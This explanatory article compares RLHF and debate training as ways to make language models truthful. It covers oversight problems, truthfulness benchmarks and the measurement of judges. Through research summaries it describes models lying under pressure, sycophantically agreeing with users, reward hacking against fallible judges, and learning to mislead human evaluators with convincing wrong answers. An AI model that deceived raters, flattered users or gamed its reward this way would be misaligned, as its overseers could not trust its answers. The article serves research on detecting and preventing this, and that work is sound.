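# Debate training and RLHF compared: which makes language models more truthful?

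## The two training methods and the question between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and debate training both train a language model on judgements of its answers. In RLHF, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In debate training, an opposing model attacks an answer before a judge decides, and the answer earns a reward only if the judge still accepts it. RLHF is standard practice, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and it remains experimental. Their proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a model trained by debate should make fewer false claims than a model trained on approval alone.

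### What reinforcement learning changes

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from very large collections of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model gains factual knowledge and some ability to reason this way, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains. It does not learn to answer a question and then stop. Lambert's book of the same title shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, also names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

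Part of that further training is imitation, in which people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the whole answer receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write the ideal answer first. As Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one.

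The language model being trained is called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the complete answer, and the *reward* is the score the answer earns. A thermometer reading is enough to determine the thermostat's reward, but assessing an answer's quality usually requires an opinion, so a *judge*, either a person or another model, gives the verdict that sets the reward. To measure how often judges make mistakes, experimenters use questions whose correct answer, the *ground truth*, they know but withhold from the judge.

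### One question under each method

Suppose a user asks whether it is dangerous to take drug A with drug B. It is, because drug A slows the body's breakdown of drug B, but the judge has no training in pharmacology.

Under RLHF, the policy writes two answers to the question of whether two drugs are safe together. One is fluent and reassuring, and says that doctors prescribe both drugs widely and most patients take them without trouble. The other warns against the combination but gives a confusing explanation of liver enzymes. A human rater picks the better answer. Many such choices are used to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would like a given answer, and the policy is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and about 31,000 prompts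 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. If raters tend to choose the reassuring answer, the reward model learns to score reassurance highly and the policy learns to reassure. No later step checks whether the two drugs are safe together.

Under debate training the policy, in the role of *proposer*, gives one answer, for example that drugs A and B are safe to combine. A *critic* replies that drug A slows the breakdown of drug B, so that an ordinary dose builds up to a harmful level. The judge reads the question, the answer and the objection, then accepts or rejects the answer. The proposer earns a reward if the judge accepts it, and the critic earns one if the judge rejects it. One model can play both roles under different instructions, which is called self-play. The format varies (in the 2018 proposal both players name an answer and then take turns), but the incentive is much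 the same. If the critic can find the flaw and the judge can follow the objection, a false answer that would have pleased the judge now loses, so the proposer does better to answer "dangerous" from the start.

The critic can earn its reward by arguing against a true answer. If the proposer had correctly warned against combining the drugs, the critic would still have been rewarded for persuading the judge to reject the warning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie. They can tolerate this because they keep only the proposer's first answer once the model is in use, so the person asking about the drugs never sees the critic's arguments. The critic can do more harm during training, because whenever it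 persuades the judge to mark down a true answer, it trains the policy in the wrong direction.

### Other places to get the reward

Two methods closely related to RLHF get their reward from a different source. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model. That model's preferences can train a reward model, as human preferences do in RLHF, or the model can score each answer itself, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls direct RLAIF. The reason for using a model is largely practical. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that a single attempt at a long task can reach millions of tokens, which is too long for a person to judge quickly. They expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while models do the grading.

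In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer against the ground truth, so the reward doesn't depend on opinion. For the drug question, someone would need to record "dangerous" as the correct answer beforehand, and the policy would earn 1 for matching it and 0 for anything else. This suits mathematics and programming, where checking is automatic. It also leaves little need for a judge, so research on judges uses RLVR mainly for comparison. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, uses it as an approximate ceiling on what a policy could reach with a judge's verdicts as its reward.

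Debate training can use either a human or a model as the judge. It adds an objection, which the judge reads alongside the answer. An experiment that compared debate before a model judge with RLHF from human raters would change both the type of judge and whether the judge sees an objection, so it would not show which change caused the result.

### When the rater cannot check

On easy questions, the answers people approve of tend to be true. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The preferred answer was Ramaphosa, which is correct and which anyone could have looked up in a few seconds.

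But a rater without the training to check an answer to the drug question has to judge it by tone, apparent confidence, length, or fit with what they already believed, and the policy learns from those judgments. Any feature of an answer that raises approval raises the reward, whether or not the answer is true, so the policy can learn to mislead raters without any intention to deceive. The risk grows with the difficulty of the task. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites evidence that RLHF on complex tasks can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

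The more general problem is how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors, which researchers call scalable oversight. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human can still do. If a person can demonstrate a task, a model can learn it by imitation. If a person cannot perform a task but can recognise when it is done well, such as a robot's backflip, human preferences are enough. On the hardest tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. The 2018 proposal has models point out such flaws, and then point out flaws in those criticisms, until the dispute narrows to a point the person can settle.

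OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the proposal, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Jurors who could not have done the experts' work may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument. The summary also warns that people might judge badly even after the debate has narrowed to the simplest disputed fact, or might believe whatever they want to believe. In that case, a critic only gives the judge a second piece of persuasive writing. Much of the disagreement over debate training is about whether the critic's attack gives the judge usable information or just more rhetoric to resist.

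### A different technique with the same name

Much of the published work on "multi-agent debate" studies a way for models to answer questions together, not a method for training them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the procedure: several models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then take a majority vote. If three models were given the drug question, two might answer "safe" at first and switch after reading the third's warning, or the third might switch to "safe" after reading theirs. In either case, no judge sets a reward and no model learns anything, so the next user's question goes to the same unchanged models.

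The evidence for this technique is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion on seven language benchmarks and found that voting alone accounted for most of the gains. They also give a mathematical account in which the models' beliefs form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current one. In that account, discussion changes individual models' beliefs but does not, by itself, make them more likely to be right on average.

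*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found a similar result with 23 small models. Discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 6.6 points on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 5.7 points on CSQA (common-sense questions). The advantage disappeared when discussion was compared with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model, which used the same budget. On CSQA, the majority vote beat discussion by 2.3 points. Discussion did correct errors, and the transcripts contained more helpful changes of answer than harmful ones, but independent sampling improved accuracy at least as much.

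These findings are evidence against using computation at answer time for multi-agent discussion. They have little bearing on debate training, where the argument happens during training and is meant to correct the reward. For the same reason, a success for multi-agent discussion would not be evidence that debate training works.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of the two methods would train two copies of the same policy, one with RLHF and the other with debate, using the same questions, raters from the same pool, and the same budget. It would then check both policies' answers to new questions against the ground truth. Ideally, the critic would be the only difference between the two training runs.

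It is hard to compare the two methods without changing anything else. In RLHF, a rater normally picks the better of two answers, whereas the judge of a proposer and a critic accepts or rejects a single answer. Unless the experiment uses the same kind of verdict for both methods, the form of the question becomes a second difference. A rater also needs longer to read a debate than an answer, so which method does better could depend on whether the experiment gives both the same number of verdicts or the same number of paid hours.

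Computation raises the same difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2018 summary that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly. When one model plays both parts, some of its training goes into learning to criticise, so it gets less practice at answering unless it is given more computation. It would be sensible to report comparisons both at equal computation and at equal practice in answering.

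The test would also need to check the policies at several points in training. A policy trained against a fallible judge can improve for a while and then get worse as it learns to exploit the judge's errors, a problem called *reward hacking*. A single check could measure one method at its peak and the other well past it. Developers who lack the ground truth cannot tell when a policy peaks, so how well a method maintains its performance over long training matters to them at least as much as its best score.

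The main measurement would be *proposer accuracy*, the share of the policy's own answers that are correct when no critic is present. Much of the research on debate reports *judge accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are correct. Better verdicts should lead to better training, but that link needs its own evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measures how debate affects judges' accuracy. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic debate condition, people chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.6% of the time afterwards. When a single model argued for an answer unopposed, a set-up called *consultancy*, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a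 significant change.

That is encouraging evidence about the verdicts people could give, but consultancy is a harsh stand-in for RLHF. The experimenters assign the consultant a true or false answer, while a policy under RLHF chooses its own. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. Carro and colleagues also trained no model, so their figures cannot show what a policy would have learned from those verdicts.

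As of October 2026, no published study has run a fair test of this kind with human raters. The closest experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, used a language model as the judge and mathematics problems as the questions.

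## How truthfulness is measured

A language model can make the same false statement for different reasons, and each reason requires a different test. Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that drugs A and B are safe to combine. It may have learned nothing about the interaction, or it may be repeating a common mistake. It may answer correctly when the question is neutral but incorrectly when the user, or the company whose instructions it follows, clearly wants reassurance. It may also be guessing while sounding like an expert.

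*Truthfulness* is the degree to which a model's assertions are true, and *honesty* is the degree to which they match its beliefs. A model that believes and repeats an error from its training data is honest but untruthful. A training method can improve one without changing the other.

### Factual accuracy

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each written to have one indisputable answer. An example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", to which the answer is Michio Sugeno. Two people answered each question independently, and the OpenAI team dropped any question on which the two disagreed. To make the set hard, the team also kept only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong.

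A language model compares each response with a reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that hedges between answers gets no credit. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst, but a response that names him and adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is graded incorrect.

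The usual summary is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. With C correct answers and A attempts on N questions, it simplifies to:

F = 2C / (N + A)

In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and almost never declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-4o ranks higher by F-score (38.4 to 35.0), even though it made far more false statements.

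The F-score can also reward guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. One more guess, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F whenever p is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% can therefore expect to raise its score by guessing whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues offer an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. If that penalty is one point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than GPT-4o, at −7.2 points per hundred questions against −22.6. The share of false answers therefore matters as much as the share of correct ones when comparing training methods.

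In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and gave numerical answers an acceptable range, so that any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022 degrees counts as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on the new set, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. Both were leading models in September 2025, and their successors may do better. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three earlier models had all missed, so the score doesn't show how often Gemini gets everyday facts wrong.

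Both versions test only short answers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on these tests also writes accurate long answers, which can contain dozens of separate claims.

### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, has 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods. For example, when asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, many people would say arthritis, but the true answer is nothing in particular. A model's score is the share of its answers that a grader marks as true.

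TruthfulQA became well known because larger models at first did worse on it, having picked up more of what people write, including the mistakes. Even larger models reversed the trend. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use that history to warn against treating a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. Haas and colleagues now consider TruthfulQA saturated, meaning modern models score too well for the results to distinguish them.

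TruthfulQA scores also depend on the grader. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) graded the same answers with GPT-4o and the open model gpt-oss-120b, and the open model was more lenient on TruthfulQA. Training can also improve a model's recall while weakening its resistance to misconceptions. In the same comparison, a training method called FactGRPO raised a model's accuracy on 1,000 SimpleQA questions from 3.4% to 5.2%, but its TruthfulQA score dropped sharply under both graders.

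### Honesty under pressure

A model can know the right answer and still give a wrong one, and SimpleQA and TruthfulQA do not distinguish such errors from ignorance. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark compares what a model states under pressure with what it states without that pressure.

Each item starts from a proposition whose truth the researchers know, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%" (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false version would serve someone's purpose, such as a press statement or a grant proposal. In separate prompts, the researchers ask the model the question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. A language model then identifies the version of the proposition expressed in each response, and a program compares these versions.

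MASK counts a model as lying if its statement under pressure differs from the belief it expresses when asked the neutral questions, and as inaccurate if that belief differs from the truth. A model that wrongly believes the drugs are safe, and says so, is inaccurate but not lying. A lie normally requires intent to deceive, which MASK builds into its prompts and does not test for separately. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include asking a model to stand by a falsehood it has already told, to make up statistics, or to continue a draft that contains false claims.

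In early 2025, the share of MASK items on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, among ten prominent models. No model was openly honest on more than 46% of items. MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so models can score higher by evading questions, which does not count as lying. The models tested are now old, so these figures are better evidence of what the test can detect than of how current models behave.

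The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

Ren and colleagues compared the accuracy and honesty scores of 27 models with the amount of computation used to train them. The rank correlation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty mainly to design decisions and later training, when RLHF or debate would be applied. A higher score on factual questions after either method would therefore not be enough to show that the model had become more honest.

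### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues (2022), cited by Ren and colleagues, found that models change their answers to suit different audiences. The simplest test is to ask a model the same question twice, first whether drugs A and B are safe together, then the same question with a note that the user is a pharmacist and feels fairly sure they are. If the model says "dangerous" the first time and "safe" the second, it has changed its answer because of the user's opinion, without any new evidence.

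The score is the share of questions on which the model's answer moves towards the user's view. It helps to record whether each change is towards or away from the correct answer, since a model that drops a wrong answer after a correct hint has become more accurate. A steady answer isn't necessarily true, because a model that says "safe" to every user passes this test even when that answer is wrong.

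### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration on SimpleQA in two ways. First, they asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but every model they tested overstated its confidence. Second, they asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. The two were roughly equal for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model.

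A small model's uncertainty shows in how much its answers to the same question vary, and training does not easily improve on this signal. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. Training with the answer key, or with a far stronger judge, made them no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed.

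### What debate studies count

Debate studies sort the judge's verdicts on the proposer's answers into four groups:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

With N answers in all, the common measures are:

- Proposer accuracy = (TP + FN) / N
- Proposer's win rate = (TP + FP) / N
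- Judge accuracy = (TP + TN) / N
- Macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Of the five measures, only proposer accuracy shows how often the policy's answers are true. The win rate is the share of answers that the judge accepts, which is also the proposer's average reward if the rules add no other bonuses or penalties. When the same model plays two debaters defending rival answers, its overall win rate is 50% whatever it argues. The useful comparison is then between its win rate when defending the correct answer and its win rate when defending the wrong one.

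Judge accuracy is simple but can mislead, because it depends on how many of the answers are correct. A judge that accepts every answer is 60% accurate if 60% of the answers are correct and 90% accurate if 90% are, though it has checked nothing. For this reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer macro-F1 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for correct and wrong answers, and a judge that accepts everything scores zero on the wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues also score the critic this way, treating its agreement or disagreement with the proposer as a verdict, to examine whether it has information the judge lacks.

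The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between whether an answer is correct and whether the judge accepts it. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. If the judge accepts everything, the formula divides by zero, and the result is 0 by convention. Kenton and colleagues use MCC because it draws on all four groups (right and wrong answers, accepted and rejected) and depends less than accuracy does on how many answers are correct. It also reflects errors in both directions, whether the proposer persuades the judge to accept wrong answers or the critic persuades it to reject right ones. In their experiment, they define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training.

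### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a policy trains against a fixed judge with no critic, and an experimenter checks 100 of its answers early in training and 100 more later. At the early check, 60 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 24 of the 40 wrong ones. At the later check, 55 are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 36 of the 45 wrong ones.

| | Early | Later |
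|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (TP) | 54 | 54 |
| Correct, rejected (FN) | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong, accepted (FP) | 24 | 36 |
| Wrong, rejected (TN) | 16 | 9 |
| Reward (win rate) | 78% | 90% |
| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 63% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| MCC | 0.35 | 0.30 |

For the early check, the top of the MCC fraction is 54 × 16 − 24 × 6 = 720. The bottom is the square root of 78 × 60 × 40 × 22, or about 2,029, so the MCC is about 0.35. For the later check, the same steps give 450 divided by about 1,492, or 0.30.

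The reward rose by 12 points while the share of true answers fell by 5 points. The judge accepted 54 correct answers both times, so the whole increase came from accepting 12 more wrong answers. Early on, it accepted 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Later it accepted 98% and 80%, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to 18. The judge had not changed, but the policy had learned to write answers that this judge accepts.

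A developer without the ground truth would see only the reward, which was the only measure that improved. A real experiment would need far more than 100 answers per check, because differences as small as those in proposer accuracy and MCC could easily be due to chance.

### Why better verdicts do not prove a more truthful model

Judge accuracy can rise in an experiment that trains no model, as it did in the human trials by Carro and colleagues. If the experimenters also assign each debater an answer to defend, they set the share of true answers themselves, usually at half. Such results are relevant to a model's truthfulness only if training with more accurate verdicts makes models more truthful.

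In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a medical question-answering model with four checkers, each of which decided whether the evidence supported a claim. Whether a checker could train the model depended on the spread of scores it gave during training, not on its accuracy on held-out examples. If a checker gives nearly every answer the same score, the model cannot learn from it which answers are better, even if the checker is accurate on a test set.

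It also matters which verdicts are wrong. Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives are worse than false negatives, because they teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. Yue's experiments suggest that false negatives can do more damage than this. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model it trained then refused 98% of new questions of that type. When Yue changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, refusals rose from 5% to 90%, even with a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Twelve verdicts in a large training set hardly affect a judge's average accuracy, and Yue adds that the model's overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the loss either. A fair comparison of RLHF and debate would therefore have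 to break results down by type of question.

### How far correct mathematics stands in for truth

The debate experiments that measure proposer accuracy mostly use mathematics, programming or logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer. One advantage of these tasks is that persuasive writing cannot make the program accept a wrong answer. Another is that a policy can still mislead a judge with a wrong solution that reads well, which is the main danger of training on approval.

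Kenton and colleagues ask their judge to decide only whether the final answer is correct, so a solution that reaches the right number through false steps counts as fully correct. Their rules also penalise a response with no final answer. The policy therefore has no incentive to abstain when it is uncertain, and the experiment cannot show whether debate makes a model better calibrated. Mathematics problems of this sort also rarely involve popular misconceptions or a user who hopes for a particular result.

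Accuracy also depends on skill. A policy that gets more problems right may have become better at mathematics without becoming more likely to tell a worried user the truth about two drugs. A fall in accuracy late in training is easier to interpret. The policy was solving such problems earlier, so a likely explanation is that the reward has pushed it towards answers that convince the judge.

### Measuring truth with another judge

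Outside mathematics and code, experimenters are tempted to use a language model to judge whether answers are true. This works well in SimpleQA because the grader is given the reference answer and only has to compare the response with it. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

Without a reference answer, the grader has to judge for itself whether an answer is correct. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested three automated judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells from six retrieval systems, which look up published papers before answering. Without the reference answers, even the frontier model's agreement fell to 0.557, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Giving it the retrieved passages raised this only to 0.576. The questions asked for figures that summarise dozens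 or hundreds of papers, and a handful of passages is not enough to check them.

The problem gets worse when the same kind of judgement is also used as the reward. The FactGRPO reward counted every claim that the evidence supported, and the model learned to add supported but irrelevant claims. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a similar failure in retrieval systems trained for faithfulness, which requires their sources to support each sentence they write. A sentence copied from a source always passes, so copying more sentences increases the reward, whether or not they help answer the question.

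The usual defences caused other problems. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty on copying made the model decline most questions. All these standard approaches raised the faithfulness reward, but two language models that compared whole answers preferred none of the trained models to the untrained one. These judges also had no answer key, so their verdicts are weaker evidence than a check against the ground truth.

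## What RLHF rewards, and what it does to truthfulness

RLHF never checks an answer against the facts, so its effect on truthfulness depends on what raters notice and how later training steps use their choices.

### From a choice to a policy

Once raters have chosen between pairs of answers, a and b, developers fit the reward model r so that the gaps between its scores predict those choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

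P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the drug example, suppose that 20% of raters know about the interaction and always choose the warning, while the other 80% choose the reassuring answer three times out of four. The reassuring answer then wins 60% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the false answer. The informed raters reduce the gap, but they would have to make up more than a third of the pool for the true answer to score higher.

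The policy is then trained to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. β sets the price of moving away. For a fixed reward, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

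π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the drug question has only two possible answers, and the starting model gives the warning 70% of the time. With β = 1, training raises the share of reassuring answers from 30% to 39%. With β = 0.1, the share rises to 96%. Raters were split only 60:40, but the policy gives the reassuring answer almost every time because that answer scores higher. The divergence penalty favors the starting model's behavior, whether its answers are true or false. If the starting model had given the warning 99.9% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would have left the warning at about 95%.

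Truth can affect the reward only when a rater compares two answers. It has no influence if both answers are false, since the rater still has to pick one, or if the rater prefers the false one. The reward model can add its own errors because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. If the correct answers in the data also tended to be long, it may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Finally, the policy can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

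### Overoptimisation

Researchers call that last problem reward-model overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of it in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and training proxy reward models on its preferences. This let them track both the proxy score the policy was trained to raise and the gold score it was supposed to earn. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from the starting model, then fell, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

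Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, they found that the gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

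This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It rests on treating training as choosing the best of many candidates whose quality varies at random. The best of n draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log n, and the number of comparisons limits how many candidates anyone can rank. Doubling the comparisons therefore supports only about 0.7 more units of divergence. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

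The pattern appears with more than one algorithm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with two other methods. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The other is generating many answers and selecting the one that scores best.

In these experiments, though, the "true" reward is still a proxy for raters' approval. More comparisons bring the policy closer to the answers raters prefer, whether or not those answers are true.

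### Agreement with the user

People who ask a question often reveal the answer they expect, and a reward model can easily learn to reward agreement. The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. The paper then looked for a cause in existing preference data, where answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

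Those assistants are now several generations old, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how such a preference gets into a model's behaviour. Starting from the exact form of the trained policy given above, the paper shows that training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, agreement is positively correlated with an exponential function of the reward. Under light training, the condition is simply that answers that agree receive a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

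The reward depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as how often. Suppose that in nine pairs, 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, and in a tenth pair 99% prefer the correction. Agreement wins more pairs, but the average log-odds favour correction because the preference in the tenth pair is so much stronger. A few glaring errors can therefore be enough to make the reward favour the truth. The reverse can happen when training optimises the reward more strongly, since a small number of agreeing answers with extremely high scores can then dominate.

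To test whether reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief held by the user. In some prompts, the user admitted to being unsure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

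They then tried best-of-N selection, sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger N produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others. Selecting answers with the same reward model therefore favoured the truth on most of these questions but worked against it on a large minority. In the one pair of models that Shapira and colleagues compared directly, the version with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version without it.

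RLHF probably isn't the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open checkpoints (saved versions of models at different stages of training) from five model families. It found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, dropping an answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained and present in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This behavior therefore comes from post-training, the stages after pretraining, but those stages also include imitation of written answers, so the finding doesn't show that RLHF is the cause.

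Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy researchers have not tested how people perceive the answers labeled sycophantic.

### More convincing wrong answers

A policy can also win approval from raters who have no stake in the answer by arguing better for whatever it says. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 hours of human evaluation. The models were small and are now old, but few other studies have checked people's verdicts against the ground truth before and after training.

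One task was reading comprehension. A model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two rewards. One was modeled on people's evaluations of answers and arguments on this kind of task. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

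The second task was programming, where experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test a program and decide whether it worked. There was too little human data to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

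| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

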